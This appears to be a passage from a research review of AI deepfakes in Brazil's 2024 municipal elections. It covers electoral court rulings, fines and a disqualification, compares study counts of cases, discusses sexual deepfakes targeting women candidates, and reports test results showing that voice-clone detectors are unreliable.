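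The deadline for removing falsehoods about the voting system is much stricter. Leite and Azeredo note that a 2022 TSE resolution requires their removal within two hours, with a fine for each hour of delay. The resolution's deadlines for candidate deepfakes conflict with each other.

Neither study describes a ruling that sanctioned a platform. In the case table compiled by Caballero and colleagues, none of the open cases names a social media company as a party to the appeal. This suggests that litigation focused on the people who posted the material, though it does not rule out penalties against platforms at the local level or in later cases.

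Article 9-D of the resolution also requires platforms to provide effective reporting channels, publish the results of their moderation and, in election years, assess the effect of their services on the integrity of the vote. It forbids them to sell promotion for plainly false content that could damage that integrity. Caballero and colleagues see strong signs that the TSE lacks the sanctions and procedures to enforce these duties. They think effective supervision would need audits and continuous monitoring, which is different work from judging complaints.

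### Fines

The usual fine was R$5,000, the legal minimum. The man in Potengi was fined that amount, as was each of the two candidates on the Uberlândia ticket. Mônica Costa, in Pocinhos, was fined R$6,500.

Larger fines were less common, and courts did not always impose them because of a deepfake. The Ipojuca defendants faced a fine of R$20,000 for serious criminal accusations as well as manipulated speech. In Fortaleza, the TSE (2026) refused to reduce Leitão's fine of R$15,000. A local judge in Rio de Janeiro state imposed a fine of R$25,000, the ordinary maximum for early campaigning, over Facebook posts attacking a mayor. The TRE cut the fine to R$10,000. It did not find the alleged deepfake proved, but the posts were anonymous and defamatory and urged people not to vote for the mayor.

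A complainant could therefore win a case even if the court rejected the argument about AI. Another Arapongas video put a candidate's face on a puppet. The TRE called this a crude montage at most, but still imposed a fine of R$5,000 because other parts of the video amounted to an explicit request for votes. Older campaign rules covered much of the conduct that complainants described as deepfakes.

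A well-funded campaign may accept a R$5,000 fine as the price of an effective clip, but the sum is substantial for a private citizen and is not reduced further just because the person has no campaign behind them.

### Disqualification

It is unclear whether any candidate lost a registration or office in a final ruling over an AI deepfake from the 2024 elections. Neither study describes such a case, and the Minas Gerais penalty was overturned on its first appeal. But both studies ended too early to rule it out. Caballero and colleagues stopped in September 2024, and Leite and Azeredo searched rulings up to the end of December. Complainants could file abuse-of-power suits until 19 December, and appeals could take much longer.

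In a case from Ijuí, in Rio Grande do Sul, prosecutors filed suit on 18 December 2024. On 5 November 2025 the state's regional court removed councillor Jorge Gilmar Amaral de Oliveira from office, barred him from running for eight years and annulled his votes (TRE-RS, *Recurso Eleitoral 0600813-75.2024.6.21.0023*, 2025). The decision was open to appeal to the TSE.

Amaral had joined two genuine videos of a rival candidate, Débora Vieira de Oliveira. The first was a campaign advertisement in which a supporter said she was ready for the council. It cut abruptly to a promotional clip, made months earlier for a costume party, in which she posed in lingerie. Amaral then appeared, making obscene gestures and using obscene language. He argued that he had only reused material she had published herself. The judges said the montage took both clips out of context and created a false, degrading story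 about her.

The court based the disqualification on misuse of the media, in a case that also involved political violence against a woman. It considered the video's content, its timing in the last week of the campaign and evidence that it had spread widely. Amaral had said he was surprised by how far it went, and witnesses had received it on WhatsApp. Two judges dissented in part, and the regional prosecutor's office had recommended allowing his appeal.

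The court's summary does not list Article 9-C among the legal provisions. The judges used the general law on abuse, which requires them to weigh the gravity of the conduct, rather than the clause that appears to disqualify candidates for any breach of the AI bans. The lack of synthetic content did not protect Amaral. Under the same approach, a candidate would probably not lose office over a trivial deepfake, even though the wording of Article 9-C suggests otherwise.

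### A new burden of proof in 2026

The TSE later made deepfake complaints harder to prove. In September 2026 a majority followed Justice Kássio Nunes Marques in setting three criteria for an unlawful deepfake, according to Correio do Povo's *TSE define três critérios para definir o que é deepfake ilícito*. Material must now be realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording, as Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) explains, and the ban applies only to electoral advertising. This departs from the court's reading in the Fortaleza case four months earlier.

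The realism requirement makes the disagreement over expert evidence more important. Crude edits like those in Ipojuca are easy to prove without an expert but may now fall outside the deepfake ban. A fake realistic enough to be banned is more likely to need the expert examination that the Minas Gerais judges demanded, and a campaign may be over before the results arrive.

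## How much AI misuse was found

Five studies counted AI cases from the 2024 municipal elections, and their totals range from 20 to 310. Three counted rulings in court databases, and the other two looked for suspicious content online. None estimated how much AI-made campaign material circulated nationwide.

### Rulings in court databases

Caballero and colleagues searched the TSE's database, which had inconsistencies, and the private legal database Jusbrasil for regional rulings that mentioned "deepfake" or "deep fake". By 19 September 2024 they had found 57, one of them under seal. The regional courts in Pernambuco and Santa Catarina had issued nine each.

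Official campaigning had begun only five weeks before the cut-off date, which left little time for anyone to sue over a campaign clip, lose and appeal. Of the 57 rulings, 51 (89%) concerned material from before the campaign and two concerned the campaign itself. The sample is therefore a good guide to how judges handled early campaigning, but it provides little evidence of how they handled the last weeks before the vote.

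In 14 rulings, about a quarter, the judges held that the content had no direct or indirect link to the election and lay outside the electoral courts' jurisdiction. That share covers only complaints that reached a regional court, so it doesn't measure the proportion of all political AI content that was unrelated to the election.

Leite and Azeredo searched for a broader term, "inteligência artificial", over a longer period, from 1 March to 31 December 2024. They found 310 rulings by panels of judges. They left out single-judge decisions, which included many of the urgent orders issued during the campaign. They say that not all 310 rulings discuss the AI rules, and they analysed only a selection in depth. The total is therefore the number of regional panel rulings that contain the phrase. It would include any that dismissed an allegation of AI use in one sentence, and miss any that used only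 the word "deepfake".

*Deepfakes contra candidatas nas eleições* (Azevedo, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Brasília, has the most detailed breakdown. Azevedo searched each regional court's rulings for "deepfake" and "deep fake" and discarded 36 of the 137 results as unrelated. The remaining 101 all concern the 2024 elections and include appeals decided as late as November 2025. São Paulo's court had the most rulings, and six regional courts had none.

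The judges explicitly found a deepfake in 33 of these rulings and implicitly found one in six more. In another two, they upheld a lower court's finding without discussing the term. In the other 60, they found no deepfake.

Some of the clips in the 60 cases where courts rejected the label may well have been synthetic, so the 41–60 split is not a count of fakes and false alarms. The most common reason Azevedo could identify for rejecting the label was lack of proof, in seven rulings. Other complaints failed because an appeal was late, the initial petition was defective or the clip had stayed in a private group.

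Courts did not always penalise deepfakes, even when they recognised them. In Paraná, a video showed a candidate seeming to admit that he or she feared a rival. The state's electoral court accepted that it was a deepfake but cancelled a R$10,000 fine because the video had gone to a WhatsApp group of 67 people. In Belo Campo, Bahia, a clone of the television presenter Renata Vasconcellos endorsed a candidate. The court recognised this as a deepfake but thought it too fanciful and too limited in reach to amount to abuse of the media.

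Azevedo also found that men were the targets in 61 cases, women in 11, and both in four. Another 23 had no direct target, often because a candidate had used the fake to promote himself. The Vasconcellos video is in this group, although it used a woman's face and voice. Azevedo could not classify the last two cases, one of which was under seal. White people were the targets in 57 cases and Black people in 18. Under Brazilian law, Black people include those who describe themselves as *pardo*, or mixed-race.

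Azevedo's figures give no reason to think that women in mayoral politics were less exposed to AI misuse than men, though the comparison is rough. Women were the targets in 11 of the 72 cases with a target of one gender, or 15%. They were about 13% of the white and Black mayors who won in the first round, according to election statistics she cites. Women made up about a third of all candidates in 2024, but most candidates run for the council, and AI complaints seem to have centred on mayoral races. Her figures cover only disputes that reached a regional court, so they leave out women who decided not to sue.

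### Content found online

DFRLab searched for deepfakes directly and found 78 confirmed or alleged ones about local candidates, in 67 cities, from 1 May to 27 October 2024. São Paulo had the most, with eight, and 65 of the 78 were about candidates for mayor. Forty-eight were videos, 17 were audio clips and six were images. The researchers could not establish the original format of the other seven.

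No reliable tool can scan social networks for synthetic media, so the researchers searched for mentions of it. They tracked the Portuguese terms for "deepfake" and "artificial intelligence" on news sites, blogs, X, Facebook and Instagram. They also analysed messages in 290 public WhatsApp groups and followed 815 official profiles of mayoral candidates in the state capitals.

| What the content did | Cases |
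|---|---|
| Accused a candidate of a crime or misconduct | 27 |
| Imitated a journalist or news programme | 10 |
| Misled people about political events, such as rallies, or about the ballot | 8 |
| Made a joke or satirical point | 8 |
| Showed a candidate in fake sexual images | 5 |
| Used President Lula or former president Bolsonaro | 4 |
| Promoted a scam | 1 |
| Unknown, because researchers could not obtain the material | About 15 |

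The accusations were often crude but specific to the town. In Ribeirão Pires, in São Paulo state, a mayoral candidate reported a video that used an AI version of his voice to make him seem to admit tampering with a poll. In Igarapé do Meio, Maranhão, someone altered a genuine television report about fraud in three other towns to accuse the local government.

WhatsApp was the main platform in 25 cases, Instagram in 13, TikTok in three, X in two and YouTube in one. The published breakdown lists no platform for the other 34 cases. The low figure for X is hard to interpret because the platform was offline in Brazil for much of the campaign.

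People had reported 49 of the 78 cases to the authorities, and in six cases the candidates had paid for advertisements on Meta's platforms to tell voters about the fake. The true reporting rate may be lower, because the researchers searched for news coverage, which a police report or lawsuit generates. A convincing clip that nobody questioned would not have produced such coverage.

The keyword method also produces false positives. For example, it led DFRLab to the picture of the Gravataí candidates as clowns, which people called a deepfake although it was made with ordinary editing tools.

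Santano's *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras* describes a much smaller exercise by the election observers of Transparência Eleitoral Brasil, which she coordinates. The observers covered only short TikTok videos from 4 September to 28 October, because Meta had scheduled CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram, to close in August 2024. They searched for AI-related terms, followed 975 accounts belonging to candidates, influencers and media outlets, and worked with a project that tracks AI disinformation. They checked clips with TrueMedia, a free detection tool, and ended up with 20 suspected cases.

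Most of the 20 TikTok videos were humorous or satirical, and the observers judged that none had a wide impact. Santano classes them all as electorally irrelevant and concludes that the results confirm the team's hypothesis that AI would not be widely used for disinformation in 2024. Twenty videos from one platform are too few to support that conclusion. Only three of DFRLab's 78 cases came from TikTok, compared with 25 from WhatsApp, so the observers were searching a platform where few cases had turned up. Searching for words like "AI" and "deepfakes" also favours videos whose makers are open about using AI.

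Humorous content can still be illegal. Evandro Leitão was fined for his celebrity video, which was a TikTok joke. Santano warns that electorally irrelevant content can break other laws. She gives the example of satirical clips about a romance between the São Paulo candidates Tabata Amaral and Pablo Marçal, which she thinks might fall under the crime of political violence against women.

### Alerts to the TSE

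The official figures are much larger, but they have no separate count for AI. Anyone can report electoral disinformation through SIADE, the TSE's alert system. The TSE's *Relatório de Ações e Resultados Eleições 2024* (2024) lists 5,250 alerts between 4 June and 27 October. Staff archived 1,972 that lacked basic information or fell outside the programme's scope. They sent 1,287 to the regional courts, a third of them to São Paulo's, and 2,127 to digital platforms, mainly WhatsApp. These three figures total more than 5,250, so some alerts must have gone to more than one destination. Public bodies working with the TSE, such as the police and prosecutors, followed up at least 70.

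The system accepts reports of every kind of disinformation that the resolution covers, including false claims about voting machines, and the TSE does not say how many of the alerts involved deepfakes. The court calls the system crucial for identifying and passing on alerts, and says its cooperation with the platforms is essential to public trust. The figures aren't enough to test that judgment, because they mostly record where alerts were sent rather than how much false material was removed. They match DFRLab's findings on one point, the importance of WhatsApp.

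### Why there is no total

These counts use different units (rulings, incidents, videos and alerts), and the same clip can appear in several of them. The spoof news flash from Icatu is among the rulings that both Leite and Azeredo and Azevedo discuss, and DFRLab and Caballero and colleagues both discuss the Gravataí clowns. Adding the totals would count some clips more than once and miss every clip that nobody reported, discussed or took to court.

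Nobody knows how much AI-made campaign material there was, so there is no way to calculate a rate of misuse. DFRLab found cases in 67 cities, or 1.2% of Brazil's 5,569 municipalities, but its researchers followed candidates' accounts only in the state capitals. Elsewhere, they relied largely on someone publicly using the right keyword. In a town with no news site, several deepfakes could have circulated in private WhatsApp groups without being counted.

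The court data also cover private messages poorly. A judge sees a message from a closed group only if a member passes it on, and many regional courts then wanted evidence that it had spread. The number of rulings from each state also depends on how readily local parties sue. São Paulo's lead in Azevedo's sample may therefore reflect the state's size and its parties' readiness to sue as much as the number of deepfakes there.

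Regional judges recognised a deepfake, explicitly or implicitly, in 39 of the rulings that Azevedo read. This is the most reliable figure, but it is a minimum. The count of 78 incidents is broader but less reliable, because it includes both confirmed fakes and allegations, some of which may be false.

### Recordings that nobody could verify

An audio clip spread on WhatsApp during the run-off for mayor of Fortaleza. In it, a voice that sounded like the candidate André Fernandes, who had fallen behind in the polls, discussed paying pastors and community leaders to buy votes. Fernandes said the clip was a deepfake and accused his opponent, Leitão, of making it. When DFRLab published its findings in November 2024, he had not provided evidence of this. The fact-checking group Projeto Comprova had given the audio to experts and run it through detection tools, but the results were inconclusive.

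A similar dispute arose in Palmas, the capital of Tocantins. On 23 September the candidate Júnior Geo broadcast a recording on television in which a voice attributed to his opponent, Janad Valcari, called an employee an "idiot". Valcari said the recording was fake. The case was still under investigation in November.

Either recording may be fake. But if one of them is genuine, the person who called it fake is deceiving voters, and a count of "alleged deepfakes" would attribute AI misuse to the wrong side. Once voters know that voices can be cloned, a politician can more easily dismiss an embarrassing recording, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. The 2024 studies offer no way to measure how often this happened.

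Detection software is not yet good enough to settle such disputes. In *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* (2026), Gris, Casanova and colleagues tested three detectors on speeches by 40 members of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies. They used 2,000 genuine recordings and 36,000 fakes, which they made by cloning voices, converting one speaker's voice into another's or replacing part of a real recording. Two detectors classified almost everything as fake, including at least 90% of the genuine speech. The best one flagged 42% of genuine recordings as fake and missed about a quarter of the fakes.

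Those error rates make a positive result weak evidence. If a disputed recording is considered equally likely to be real or fake, a flag from the best detector raises the probability that it is fake from 50% to only about 64%, because the detector flags fakes less than twice as often as it flags genuine speech.

Small edits were even harder to detect. The researchers had a language model choose minimal changes that altered a speaker's meaning, such as turning "approved" into "rejected" or 15% into 51%. In its normal mode, the best detector caught 9% of these, partly because it examined only the first four seconds of a recording. When the researchers ran it over the whole clip, it caught 16%.

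The detector's error rate also depended heavily on file format. It wrongly flagged 19% of genuine recordings after MP3 compression and 95% after compression in OGG, another common format. The software may therefore flag a genuine clip as synthetic just because it was compressed as it passed through several phones.

Gris and colleagues tested automatic tools, mostly against voice generators newer than those available in 2024. A human expert with the original file, the phone that recorded it and a witness to the conversation could do better than these tools. But people checking a WhatsApp clip during a campaign seldom have the file, the phone or the witness.

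### Sexual deepfakes

DFRLab lists five reported targets of sexual deepfakes, all of them women: Tabata Amaral and Marina Helena in São Paulo, Letícia Arsenio in Rio de Janeiro, Suéllen Rosim in Bauru and Loreny Caetano in Taubaté. Caballero and colleagues found no ruling about such deepfakes in their sample.

Timing probably explains part of this gap. An X account posted two fake images of Amaral on 7 September, 12 days before the search for rulings closed. Caballero and colleagues cite press reports about her, Helena and the other women, all dated 24 September or later. Even if someone had filed a complaint quickly, an appeal ruling by the cut-off would have been unlikely.

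A search of electoral appeals would also miss the police reports and criminal complaint that three of the women filed. The two images of Amaral were stills, so the deepfake ban did not apply to them.

Caballero and colleagues suggest that a complaint can also bring more publicity or expose a woman to further threats and violence. The Amaral post had 2,200 likes and 138 shares when DFRLab looked at it, and a lawsuit would have drawn more attention to the images. The absence of rulings is therefore weak evidence about how common the abuse was. The count of five women is also a minimum, since it includes only those whose cases became public.

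### Comparison with 2026

Even a reliable count from the October 2026 general elections would not show what the 2024 studies missed, and the two years would be hard to compare. General-election disputes start in the higher electoral courts, so a search of regional appeals would find a different set of cases. Fewer clips would also count as unlawful deepfakes under the TSE's narrower definition of September 2026. Santano expected much more AI-generated content in 2026 than in 2024, and Gris and colleagues note that tools that can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio are now widely available. Deepfakes could therefore have become more common while courts recognised them less often. A useful comparison would need to repeat the 2024 searches with the same terms and sources, and keep confirmed fakes separate from allegations.
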